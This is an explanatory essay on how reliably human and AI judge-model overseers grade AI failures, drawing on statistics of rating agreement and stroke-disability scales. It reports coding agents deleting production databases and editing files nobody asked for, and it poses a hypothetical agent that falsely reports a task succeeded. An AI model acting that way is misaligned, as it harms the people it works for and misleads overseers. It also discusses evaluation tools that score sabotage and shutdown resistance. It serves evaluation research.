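# Grading the severity of AI failures: reliability at the extremes and in the middle of the scale

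## Severity scales, raters and what it means to judge reliably

Developers and researchers who test AI systems often grade a system's behaviour with a number for how harmful or how good it was. The grade comes from an overseer, which is either a person or an AI model, called a judge model. Anthropic has used a judge model in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its test kit, Petri, simulates conversations with the new model, and the judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

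Suppose two overseers grade the actions of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). In one case, the agent destroyed a company's production database, the live copy its customers depend on. Both overseers grade this a 10. In another case, a user asked the agent to fix one function, and it did, but it also rewrote a settings file the user had never mentioned. One overseer grades this a 3 and the other a 6.

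In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and the outage lasted 30 hours (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported a similar loss the previous summer, when an agent from Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on changes. Unrequested edits are more routine. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks.

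The two overseers who differ over the settings file may agree on all the facts. One may have given it a 3 because the user can easily restore the file, and the other a 6 because the agent had no permission to touch it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) separates these considerations by asking a judge model for two scores from 1 to 10, one for how far the agent went beyond what the user authorised and one for the impact, including whether anyone can reverse it.

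A common claim is that overseers judge the worst and the most harmless behaviour reliably, and the behaviour in between unreliably. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, reported a version of this for their judge model, whose scores matched human scores most consistently in the lowest and highest ranges. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "reliable" means.

### Two ordinal scales

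An ordinal scale is a set of grades that have an order but are not guaranteed to be equally far apart. Stroke trials use one called the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) to record how disabled a patient is, usually 90 days after the stroke. The table paraphrases its seven grades from *The Evolution of the Modified Rankin Scale* (Broderick, Adeoye and Elm, 2017). The last column gives the utility of each state, a measure of how desirable it is to patients, as used in the DAWN stroke trial.

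| Grade | Label | What the patient can do | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms | Everything | 1 |
| 1 | No significant disability | All usual activities, despite some symptoms | 0.91 |
| 2 | Slight disability | Manages alone, but has given up some former activities | 0.76 |
| 3 | Moderate disability | Walks unaided, but needs some help | 0.65 |
| 4 | Moderately severe disability | Needs help to walk and with bodily needs | 0.33 |
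| 5 | Severe disability | Bedridden and incontinent, with constant nursing | 0 |
| 6 | Dead | | 0 |

Utility falls by 0.32 from grade 3 to grade 4, more than three times the fall from grade 0 to grade 1. Grade 5 and death have the same utility. Broderick and colleagues also list another set of weights that puts grade 5 at −0.1, below death, so even the order of the most severe grades is open to argument.

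Scores for AI misbehaviour are also ordinal, though they look more like measurements. Bloom, an open-source tool for testing AI models, has a judge model read each test conversation and score from 1 to 10 how much the tested model showed a specified behaviour, such as sabotage or resistance to shutdown. The grades are often defined in less detail than those of the mRS. A sample power-seeking scale on Petri's *Scorer* page defines 1 as "no power-seeking" and 10 as "active power acquisition attempts", but doesn't describe the eight grades between them. In *Interpreting Results*, Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, advises users to compare runs scored under the same rubric, because differences between runs are more informative than the absolute scores.

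### Agreement, accuracy and consistency

Agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same case the same grade. Consistency is the extent to which one rater gives the same case the same grade twice. Clinical researchers call agreement inter-rater reliability and consistency intra-rater reliability (Taylor-Rowan, Wilson and colleagues, 2018, *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials*). Accuracy is the extent to which a rater's grades match the true ones.

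Raters can agree with each other and be consistent over time, yet still be wrong. Suppose an agent has to move old customer records into an archive and then clear the table that held them. It reports that both steps succeeded, and two overseers who read the report each give the run a 2 for harm. In fact the archive is empty, the records are gone for good, and the case is a 9 by the wording of the scale. The overseers agree perfectly, and each would probably give another 2 if they read the same report next week. But both ratings are seven grades too low because both overseers relied on the agent's own account.

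Judge models can be very consistent when they score the same transcript repeatedly. When Gupta and colleagues had judge models score each of 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are correct, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Accuracy is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a true grade for comparison. AI behaviour often has no such grade on record, so researchers use careful human labels instead. "Accuracy" then means agreement with a particular group of people, who may share a blind spot with the judge they are checking.

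### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two raters grade the same. In this invented example, two overseers, A and B, each sort the same 100 transcripts into three grades.

| | B: mild | B: moderate | B: severe | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mild | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| A: moderate | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| A: severe | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
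| Total for B | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on the 40, 12 and 13 cases along the diagonal, so percentage agreement is 65%. Some of that is luck. Two overseers who graded without reading anything, but used each grade as often as A and B do, would still coincide now and then. Kappa removes this chance agreement. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would give. To find p_e, multiply the two overseers' shares for each grade and add the results: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.375. Kappa is then (0.65 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

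Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly every case gets the same grade. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), two judge models labelled 80 pieces of changed code, 60 from AI models and 20 from the software's developers, according to whether the task required each change. They agreed on 72 of the 80 (90%), yet kappa was only 0.63. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 73% of the pieces, which is possible only if both judges gave the same label to most of them.

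Plain kappa penalises confusing mild with moderate as heavily as confusing mild with severe, while weighted kappa penalises near misses less. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a two-grade miss is penalised four times as heavily as a one-grade miss. Weighted kappa for the table above is 0.64. *Transforming self-reported outcomes from a stroke register to the modified Rankin Scale* labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so the two overseers' agreement is moderate by plain kappa and substantial by weighted kappa. The gap can be wider on a longer scale. When pairs of physicians graded 100 stroke patients on the mRS, van Swieten, Koudstaal and colleagues (1988), in *Interobserver agreement for the assessment of handicap in stroke patients*, found 65% agreement, a kappa of 0.56 and a weighted kappa of 0.91.

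Rank correlation measures only whether two raters put the cases in the same order. The common version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its position in that rater's ranking and correlates the positions. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It does not reflect rater strictness, a rater's habit of giving harsher or milder grades than others for the same cases. If one overseer scores three transcripts 2, 4 and 7 and another scores them 4, 6 and 9, their rank correlation is 1 even though they disagree on every grade. Gupta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between Claude Opus 4.1's scores as judge and human scores on 40 transcripts. That figure cannot show whether a 7 from the judge means the same as a 7 from a human, which matters in Bloom because the tool's headline rate counts the conversations that score 7 or more.

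Counting that way dichotomises an ordinal scale, which means splitting it into two groups at one cut point. Stroke trials do this when they call an mRS score of 0 or 1 a good outcome and any higher score a bad one. The mRS has six possible cut points, and stroke researchers have long disputed whether to split it at all.

### Three propositions in one claim

The claim that overseers are reliable at the extremes runs together three propositions:

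1. **Agreement.** Raters agree more at the ends of a scale than in the middle.
2. **Accuracy.** Their grades are more accurate at the ends.
3. **Detection.** Overseers notice catastrophic failures when these occur.

Agreement is the easiest to test, since it takes only two raters and one set of cases, but the result can depend on which rater's grades are the starting point. In the table above, B agreed with 80% of A's mild grades, 40% of A's moderate grades and 65% of A's severe grades, which seems to fit the claimed pattern. A agreed with 80% of B's mild grades, 48% of B's moderate grades and 52% of B's severe grades, so agreement at the severe end is barely better than in the middle. A single kappa for the whole table doesn't show these differences. A study that reports good agreement "at the top of the scale" needs to specify which rater's grades define the top.

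Overseers who grade accurately will also tend to agree. If two overseers each give the right grade to 95% of severe cases, they must agree on at least 90% of them. But overseers can agree without being accurate, as the empty archive shows. Testing accuracy therefore requires cases whose severity is known independently, for example because the researchers planted the failure themselves.

Detection is a separate matter, because it concerns failures that may never reach a grader. The overseers in the opening example gave the lost database a 10 after somebody had told them it was lost. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents exceed their authority on ordinary tasks, requires complete logging because any action the observer misses is also left out of the verdict. A recheck of 50 of its samples gave a kappa of 0.73, some way short of perfect agreement, but its rule-based judge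 had caught every violation that the recheck found. High agreement with incomplete detection is more worrying, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* gives a reason to expect it, having found misbehaviour that an evaluation can't detect if it checks only whether the agent finished its task.

### Severity of harm and quality of work

Severity is how bad an outcome or a behaviour is, so a high score on a severity scale is bad, while a high score on a quality scale means excellent work. Petri contains both kinds of scale. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes 38 built-in dimensions. A higher score is worse on most of them, such as "concerning", but better on a few, such as "admirable", so whether a 10 is good or bad depends on the dimension.

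The lowest grade on a severity scale records only the absence of harm. An agent that writes brilliant code and one that writes dull, correct code both get a 1 for harm, and two overseers can agree on that without judging how good the code is. To agree that a piece of work deserves a 10 rather than an 8 for quality, they have to recognise excellence, which may take as much skill as producing it. Evidence that raters agree about harmless behaviour therefore does not show that they agree about the best work. The mRS is a severity scale in this sense, because its grade 0 means only that the patient has no symptoms.

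Bloom's score measures how much of a behaviour a model showed, regardless of harm, so it fits neither description neatly. For example, one behaviour that Gupta and colleagues tested was a tendency to become increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on, and a model could score a 10 for that without harming anyone.

### Why compare with stroke research

Few fields have used one ordinal scale for as long as stroke research has used the Rankin scale, and no scale for AI behaviour has a comparable record of use and testing. John Rankin introduced the original in 1957, Charles Warlow and others gave it its present form in the 1980s, and by 1988 van Swieten and colleagues were testing whether two physicians would give the same patient the same grade. Stroke researchers have since trained and certified raters, scripted the interviews and had panels regrade patients from video. They are still checking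 how well raters agree, and *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* compares local raters with such a panel on 1,117 surviving patients.

The parallel is loose in places. Grade 6 is death, which anyone can recognise without training, and no grade of AI misbehaviour is as easy to identify. Clinicians also grade a patient's condition, while overseers grade conduct, where permission and intent can affect the grade.

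Turning scores from 1 to 10 into a rate above some threshold involves a statistical choice that stroke researchers have debated for years. *Analysis of the Modified Rankin Scale in Randomised Controlled Trials* (Nunn, Bath and Gray, 2016) found that 25 of 42 trials published between 2007 and 2014 still split the scale in two, although earlier work had shown that keeping all the grades gave more statistical power. Rater error complicates that argument. *Quantification of Errors in Ordinal Outcome Scales Using Shannon Entropy* (Mandava, Krumpelman and colleagues, 2013) used published figures for how often raters misjudge grades on the modified Rankin Scale to calculate how much error enters a trial's result when it uses the whole scale and when it splits it.

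## Why the ends of any scale attract agreement

Raters cannot record a grade beyond the end of a scale, which limits their errors there. On a ten-point scale, someone who overestimates the severity of a 5 may record a 6, but someone who overestimates a 10 still records a 10. Raters can therefore look more reliable at the ends than in the middle even when they perceive every case equally well. Researchers need to know how much agreement the scale alone would produce before they credit overseers with a special ability to recognise catastrophes.

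### A model of grading with noise

Psychologists often describe grading with a threshold model. Every case has a true severity, a point on a continuous line. The rater perceives that point with a normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation σ. Boundaries spaced Δ apart divide the line into grades, and the rater records the grade in which the perceived severity falls.

Take a case in the centre of grade 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The boundaries with grades 4 and 6 are each Δ/2 away, so the rater gets the grade right if the error is smaller than Δ/2 in both directions. The probability of that is

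2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal error falls below z standard deviations. Now take a case in grade 10 that lies Δ/2 above the boundary with grade 9. An error downwards can still push it into grade 9, but no error upwards does any harm. The probability of a correct grade is now

Φ(Δ/2σ)

If σ is half of Δ, the rater grades 68% of the first kind of case correctly and 84% of the second.

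Two raters agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake. For the case in grade 5, both are right with probability 0.68 × 0.68, or about 47%. Each rater also has a 16% chance of recording a 6 and a 16% chance of recording a 4, so matching mistakes add about 5 percentage points, for a total of 52%. For the case in grade 10, the total is 73%. The table gives the corresponding figures for lower and higher levels of noise.

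| Noise | Correct, inner grade | Correct, end grade | Two raters agree, inner grade | Two raters agree, end grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = Δ/4 | 95% | 98% | 91% | 96% |
| σ = Δ/2 | 68% | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| σ = Δ | 38% | 69% | 27% | 54% |

Within each row, the raters perceive all the cases equally well, but the end grade always has half as many errors as the inner grade because it has one neighbour instead of two. The gap is widest where the noise is greatest, so a vaguely worded scale will tend to show a larger advantage at the ends than a precise one.

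Real end grades may be even more reliable, because they have no outer limit. An agent that destroys one company's database gets a 10, and so does an agent that destroys a thousand. If σ is half of Δ, a rater gives the right grade 99.9% of the time to a case one and a half grade widths beyond the last boundary.

In this model, only the two end grades have an advantage. Grade 9 has a neighbour on each side, as grade 5 does, so raters grade a case at the centre of either one correctly exactly as often. If accuracy falls gradually from the ends towards the middle, something else must be contributing.

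High agreement at only one end of a scale may mean that the raters differ in strictness. Suppose the highest grade is 10, and one overseer grades every case one step more harshly than a colleague, where possible. If neither makes random errors, they agree on every case the colleague grades 10, because the harsher overseer can't grade it any higher, and disagree on all the others, including the harmless ones.

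### The limit on disagreement

The threshold model starts from the true severity of a case. Researchers who don't know the true severity often sort cases by the average score that several raters gave, and this creates a pattern of its own. On a scale from m to M, the variance of a set of scores with mean μ cannot exceed

(M − μ)(μ − m)

For any score x on the scale, (M − x)(x − m) is zero or more because neither factor can be negative. The average of that product over all the scores therefore can't be negative either. This average equals (M − μ)(μ − m) minus the variance, so the variance can't be larger than (M − μ)(μ − m).

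On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible standard deviation is 4.5 when the mean is 5.5, about 2.8 when the mean is 9, and zero when the mean is 10. The standard deviation reaches these limits only if every rater chooses 1 or 10, so at a mean of 5.5, half the raters would have to consider the act harmless and half catastrophic.

That example also shows how sorting cases by their mean score can mislead. Raters who split between 1 and 10 disagree about which extreme the case belongs at, yet its average puts it among the moderate cases. A case can average near 1 or 10 only if the raters mostly agree. A chart of spread against average score will therefore tend to show a hump in the middle, however well the raters recognise extreme behaviour.

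In practice, raters disagree much less than the limit allows. In *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, Pieper and Voran (2026) examined 16 datasets in which people rated the quality of speech, images or video from 1 to 5. When they fitted a scaled-down version of the limit to each dataset, the variance was about 15% to 26% of the maximum. Disagreement often varied less across the middle of the scale than this curve allows, so they proposed a more flexible curve, which must still fall to zero at both ends. In one speech dataset, the votes for 67 of the 240 recordings fell on no more than two adjacent grades, the smallest spread possible when the average is not a whole number.

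*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026), by the same two researchers, gives a reason for the zero. It assumes that votes average out to the true quality. Since 5 is the highest vote, a recording whose true quality is 5 must then get a 5 from everyone. The threshold model doesn't make this assumption. With σ at half of Δ, the case in grade 10 gets an average score of about 9.8, because every error lowers the score. Averages at the ends therefore move towards the middle even if no rater has a central tendency bias, the habit of avoiding the end grades.

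### Why a wide range of cases raises a correlation

A correlation between raters depends on how much the cases differ as well as on how much noise the raters add. Pieper and Voran derive the correlation between the true values and the average of n votes:

ρ = √( V / (V + v/n) )

Here V is the variance of the true values and v is the average variance of the votes for a single item. Suppose one overseer grades transcripts with a noise variance of 1. If true severity has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between the grades and the truth is 0.95. If the transcripts are more alike and the standard deviation is 1, the correlation is only 0.71, even though the overseer is just as precise.

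A researcher who computes a correlation over all transcripts, and then over only those with scores from 4 to 7, should therefore expect the second correlation to be lower. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, showed this with two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94 across 17 people, but only 0.88 among those with a flow below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among the rest. Bland and Altman called it absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well in each group than in everyone together. They recommended looking at the differences between the readings instead. These showed that one meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the other or 76 above it, which is too large a gap for clinical use despite the high correlation.

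The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases, has the same weakness. Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, reanalysed two raters' scores for how far clinicians involved patients in decisions in 311 recorded consultations. The same two raters used the same instrument throughout, but the coefficient was 0.82 in one group of patients, 0.64 in another and 0.30 in a third. The consultations differed from each other much less in the group with the lowest coefficient than in the group with the highest, although the estimated rater noise was also about twice as large there.

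The way researchers choose samples can inflate agreement in studies of judge models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and AI scores for how guarded each model was. When averaged by model over 300 samples, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. The researchers had picked those samples from the low, middle and high thirds of the AI judges' scores, and they warn that this wide range inflates the correlation. It was 0.63 when the AI judges' averages covered all 2,500 samples, although part of that drop may have come from including samples that no human had rated. On individual samples, the correlation was 0.60 for guardedness and only 0.14 for deference.

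For the same reason, rankings of whole systems can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which examines AI judges of search results, argues that adding more varied systems to a comparison raises the correlation between AI and human rankings, even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

### Unmistakable cases and difficult trade-offs

Some extreme cases really are easier to judge, and death is the clearest example. Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, had nine clinicians grade 400 descriptions of things that went wrong in hospitals, on a scale of no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. Overall agreement was moderate (kappa 0.51). The clinicians agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm, the grade next to no harm. The threshold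 model alone would not explain why mild harm had the lowest agreement, because moderate and severe harm also have a grade on either side. A likelier explanation is that a trivial injury is harder to distinguish from no injury than severe harm is from death.

A clear marker such as death helps raters agree only on what it directly establishes. *Mortality review as a tool to assess the contribution of healthcare-associated infections* describes reviewers in 11 European countries who examined 291 cases of patients who had died and judged whether an infection caught in care had contributed. Agreement was 84% for "definitely", 73% for "possibly" and 65% for "no". For bloodstream infections, agreement on "no" fell to 44%. Although the deaths were certain, reviewers agreed less on "no", at one end of the scale for cause, than on "possibly", in the middle. An overseer of AI agents faces a similar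 question when a database has vanished and the overseer can't tell from the logs whether the agent deleted it.

Middle cases can also be hard because the considerations behind a grade conflict. If an agent switches off a company's nightly backup, an overseer might rate the likelihood of harm at 2 out of 10, its size at 9 and the difficulty of reversing it at 4. The overall score is 3.8 if likelihood gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, but 6.6 if size gets the 60% instead. Two overseers who use these different weights agree about all the facts, so neither better evidence nor a second reading will resolve their disagreement. The weights make no difference when all three ratings are 0 or all are 10.

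This keeps agreement high at the ends of the scale only if overseers average the considerations. An overseer who grades by the worst consideration alone would put a remote chance of an enormous harm near the top, while a colleague who multiplies likelihood by size would put it near the bottom.

*The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports two surveys of hospital managers responsible for quality and safety. Respondents using the newer version of the scale had trouble separating moderate harm from the neighbouring grades, mild and severe, and kappa was only 0.58 even among the more experienced. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% chose the same grade.

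The nurses in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* sometimes differed by more than one grade. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose moderate harm and 103 chose "sentinel event", a hospital term for the gravest incidents, although severe harm lies between the two. Some nurses seem to have graded what had happened and others what such an error could lead to, since random noise around one perceived severity would rarely produce two large groups so far apart. By contrast, 203 nurses called surgery on the wrong body part a sentinel event.

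### Experiments on identifying tones and lengths

Severity has no agreed unit, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement at the ends of the scale comes from the cases and how much from the scale itself. Psychologists have studied the same pattern with simpler material. In an absolute identification experiment, a participant learns a numbered series of tones, ordered by pitch or loudness, or of lines, ordered by length. The experimenter then presents one item at a time, and the participant gives its number. Every answer is either right or wrong, and the experimenter can space the items evenly.

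Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, reviewed decades of these experiments. Participants consistently identify the smallest and largest items best and those in the middle worst, a pattern known as the bow effect. This happens even when they can perfectly distinguish any two neighbouring items presented on their own. In one set of experiments on pitch, participants did no better than the equivalent of identifying about five tones perfectly, however many were in the set. Increasing the spacing between items hardly helps once neighbours are easy to distinguish, and the bow effect persists even after long practice.

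Much of the bow arises because items at the ends of the range allow mistakes in only one direction. According to Stewart and colleagues, correcting for this greatly reduces the effect. Some of it remains, however, because pairs of neighbours in the middle of the range are also easier to confuse when researchers estimate confusability from the whole pattern of answers. A preference for the end answers does not explain the bow, which also appears when participants use those answers no more often than the others.

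Theorists disagree about what causes the remainder. One proposal is that people use the two ends as anchors and count steps inwards from the nearer one, so errors build up with distance. Another is that people pay more attention to the edges of the range. In models based on memory for individual examples, end items have an advantage because they have fewer similar neighbours. Stewart and colleagues point out that these models give the advantage almost entirely to the outermost items, whereas the observed decline towards the middle is gradual. In their own model, people judge each item against the one before it and keep no lasting memory of absolute sizes. Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, also explains the advantage through comparisons with the previous item, which are less certain when the two items differ more.

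Two other findings help show whether the cause is the items or the task. *Stimulus Probability Effects in Absolute Identification* (Kent and Lamberts, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with artificial tones arranged in a circle. Each tone sounded louder than the one before, but the first also sounded louder than the last, so the set had no ends, and the bow effect disappeared. In *Absolute Memory for Tempo in Musicians and Non-Musicians*, participants who learned a set of tempos were worst at naming the central one, 101 beats a minute, yet best at producing it when given its name. They evidently remembered that tempo well, which suggests that they had difficulty choosing among the labels.

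Experience can flatten the bow or reverse it. Kent and Lamberts had participants identify ten distances between pairs of dots. When the middle distances appeared up to five times as often as the end ones, the bow almost vanished for one participant, and the other did better in the middle than towards the ends, though each kept an advantage at one outermost distance. Only two people took part in that condition, and all participants saw the correct answer after every trial, whereas overseers of AI systems seldom see one. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an overseer who has graded thousands of routine transcripts but only two catastrophes will be most accurate when grading a third.

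### Telling real reliability from built-in reliability

The threshold model predicts accuracy at the ends of the scale from accuracy in the middle alone. If raters grade a share p of middle cases correctly, they should grade (1 + p)/2 of end cases correctly with the same noise, provided the grades are equally wide and the cases sit in similar positions within them. In the invented table in the previous section, overseer B matched 40% of A's moderate grades. If A's grades were the true ones, the benchmark for the ends would be 70%. B's 80% for mild grades is above that, but the 65% for severe grades is slightly below it. The claim that Bloom's judge model matches humans best at the extremes should be checked against the same kind of benchmark.

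With several ratings per case, researchers can estimate the noise in each region of the scale. They fit the threshold model once with a single σ and once with separate values for low, middle and high severity, then compare how well the two versions predict grades left out of the fitting. Bobak and colleagues did part of this by letting rater noise vary along the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, their two raters differed by about 10 points on average, but mostly by 12 to 16 points where the average score was between 30 and 60. Their formula sets noise to zero at 0 and 100, so the higher reliability it gives near the ends is partly an assumption. Grades alone also can't distinguish low noise from a grade that covers a wide range of severity, since a rater makes few errors in either case.

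Adding grades beyond the present ends of the scale tests the effect of the edge itself. An evaluator could keep the wording of grade 10 and add grades 11 and 12 for harm to many organisations, along with some cases that deserve those grades. If grade 10's advantage came only from being at the edge, accuracy on its typical cases should fall to the level of the middle grades, from 84% to 68% when σ is half of Δ. If accuracy stays high, grade 10 has some marker that raters recognise. At the harmless end, the new grades could describe degrees of helpful conduct. Stewart and colleagues report a similar effect in experiments with tones. Participants identified two neighbouring tones almost perfectly when these were the whole set, but much less well when the same tones were in the middle of a larger set.

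Comparing cases in pairs removes the grades. An overseer sees two transcripts and says which is worse, so no answer lies at the edge of a scale. If the two cases are a distance d apart and the overseer perceives each with independent noise σ, the overseer answers correctly with probability Φ(d/(σ√2)). For cases one grade width Δ apart, with σ = Δ/2, this probability is 92% anywhere on the scale. Lower accuracy on middle pairs than on extreme pairs would be evidence that middle cases are harder to judge.

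It is hard to find pairs of failures that are equally far apart in severity. Experimenters can space tones by a constant ratio of pitch, and an evaluator could do the same with lost customer records, comparing 10 with 100 and 10,000 with 100,000. But the evaluator would still have to judge whether those two steps are equal in severity. Measuring how easily overseers tell the cases apart can't replace that judgement, because pairs chosen this way would be equally easy to tell apart everywhere on the scale, including at the ends.

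## How reliably clinicians grade disability after stroke

When two clinicians grade the same stroke patient on the mRS, they typically choose the same grade about two-thirds of the time and seldom differ by more than one grade. The best-known figures come from the 1988 study by van Swieten and colleagues, *Interobserver agreement for the assessment of handicap in stroke patients*. Ten senior neurologists and 24 residents from two centres interviewed 100 patients. Two physicians saw each patient separately, in varying pairs. Each pair's grades matched for 65 patients, differed by one grade for 32 and by two grades for 3.

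The study's weighted kappa (0.91) was much higher than its unweighted kappa (0.56) because almost all the disagreements were only one grade apart, and weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 20% of patients.

Weighted kappa with quadratic weights is

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average squared distance between the two grades for the same patient and D_e is the average squared distance that chance would give. D_o was (32 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 100 = 0.44. A weighted kappa of 0.91 then implies a D_e of about 4.9, so grades paired at random would typically have been more than two steps apart. A miss of one grade is small by comparison.

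D_e depends on the patients as well as the physicians. If the grades had been split evenly among only three neighbouring steps, D_e would have been 1.33, and the same errors would have given a weighted kappa of 0.67. The weighted kappa of 0.91 is good evidence that physicians can tell a mildly disabled patient from a severely disabled one, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a 2 from a 3. That distinction matters in a trial that counts 2 as a good outcome and 3 as a bad one.

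### Structured interviews

Later studies found anything from poor to near-perfect agreement. *Reliability of the modified Rankin Scale* (Quinn, Dawson and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 10 studies with 587 patients. Their results ranged from a kappa of 0.25 to a weighted kappa of 0.95, but this range looks wider than it is because it mixes two measures. For the standard scale, overall kappa was 0.46 and overall weighted kappa was 0.90.

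The kappa of 0.25 comes from *Reliability of the modified Rankin Scale across multiple raters* (Wilson, Hareendran and colleagues, 2005). The study had 15 raters from three stroke centres, all experienced in stroke care but from different professions. Pairs of raters assessed 113 patients at least six months after the stroke, first using only the standard definitions of the grades. The raters then learned to use a structured interview, which sets out the questions to ask, and assessed the patients again.

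| | Standard scale | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 43% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Because the structured interview always came second, the raters might have improved simply by seeing the patients again. Wilson and colleagues checked this in a separate part of the study and found no evidence that repetition alone improved agreement. However, they could not separate the effect of the interview from that of the training that came with it.

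Two raters also repeated their own assessments and were highly consistent with either method (kappa 0.81). The gap between this figure and the kappa of 0.25 between raters suggests that each rater had a stable but different understanding of the grades, because random slips alone would make raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict a colleague. Remembering the first assessment may also have made them more consistent.

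*Exploring the reliability of the modified Rankin scale* (2009) reported less encouraging results from a randomised comparison. Working in pairs, three research nurses and four stroke physicians assessed 100 patients as they would in a clinical trial. Each pair was randomly assigned to use the standard method or a structured interview. Overall kappa was 0.57 and did not differ significantly between the two methods.

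*Comparing the properties of traditional and novel approaches to the modified Rankin scale* (Tvrda, Mavromati and colleagues, 2024) lists five studies that measured agreement both with and without a structured interview. In three of them, kappa was between 0.25 and 0.44 with the standard method and rose to 0.74 or 0.75 with the interview. In the other two, which include the randomised comparison, kappa fell from 0.64 and 0.72 with the standard method to 0.50 and 0.34 with the interview. A structured interview may therefore help most where raters would otherwise interpret the grades differently. Some of this pattern could be chance, since an unusually low first result tends to be followed by a higher one.

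### Newer methods and rater training

Tvrda and colleagues compared 12 ways of applying the mRS and found higher pooled reliability for the newer ones. Kappa was 0.55 across 13 studies of the standard method and 0.94 across two studies of the Rankin Focused Assessment, a checklist of every question on which a grade depends. But they declined to recommend any single method, because few studies had tested each one and hardly any had compared them directly. They also cite the Rankin Focused Assessment as a newer method with poor validity, meaning that its grades corresponded weakly with other measures of stroke outcome.

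Agreement was higher in studies done after standard mRS training became available (kappa 0.69) than in earlier studies (kappa 0.56). The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and many of the later studies used newer methods as well as trained raters, so training may explain little of the improvement. The published results may also overstate agreement, as Tvrda and colleagues found signs that studies with poor agreement were less likely to be published.

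MacLean, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Training and Certification for the NIHSS and the mRS*, looked for more direct evidence. They included only studies that compared raters with and without training or certification, compared kinds of training, or tested the same raters before and after. Of the 23 studies that qualified, 22 concerned the NIHSS, a scale that measures impairments caused by a stroke. The other concerned the mRS and showed no benefit. They concluded that there was no compelling evidence for training on either scale, but noted that this does not prove training is ineffective.

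The single mRS study was too limited to settle the question. *Reliability of the modified Rankin Scale in clinical practice of stroke units* (Pożarowszczyk, Kurkowska-Jastrzębska and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 105 patients who moved from a stroke unit to a rehabilitation ward in a Warsaw hospital. A physician on each ward graded the patient on the day of the move. When both physicians held an mRS certificate, they agreed on 21 of 30 patients (70%). When only the stroke unit's physician held one, they agreed on 45 of 61 (74%). Only eight patients had two uncertified raters, too few to analyse. The rehabilitation physicians also knew the grade the stroke unit had given.

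Among the certified pairs, the rehabilitation physician gave the higher grade in eight of the nine disagreements. Pożarowszczyk and colleagues suggest that neurologists focus on the remaining neurological damage, while rehabilitation physicians see patients try and fail to do everyday tasks. If so, the rehabilitation physicians gave higher grades because they had seen different evidence, and certifying raters would not remove that difference.

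### Death as a recorded grade

Raters learn of a patient's death from a record or a relative and do not have to judge disability, so their agreement on grade 6 (death) is no evidence that they can grade severe disability reliably. Van Swieten and colleagues used only grades 0 to 5. When Mandava and colleagues later used those results to estimate error in trials, they had to add a grade for death and assumed that raters never get it wrong.

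Including deaths can raise an agreement figure even when raters grade survivors no more reliably. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports on PRECIOUS, a trial of treatments to prevent complications in older stroke patients in nine European countries. Local raters and a central panel agreed on 829 of the 1,117 survivors with two assessments, or 74%. Another 325 patients had died. If the researchers had counted each death as an agreement, the figure would have been 80%.

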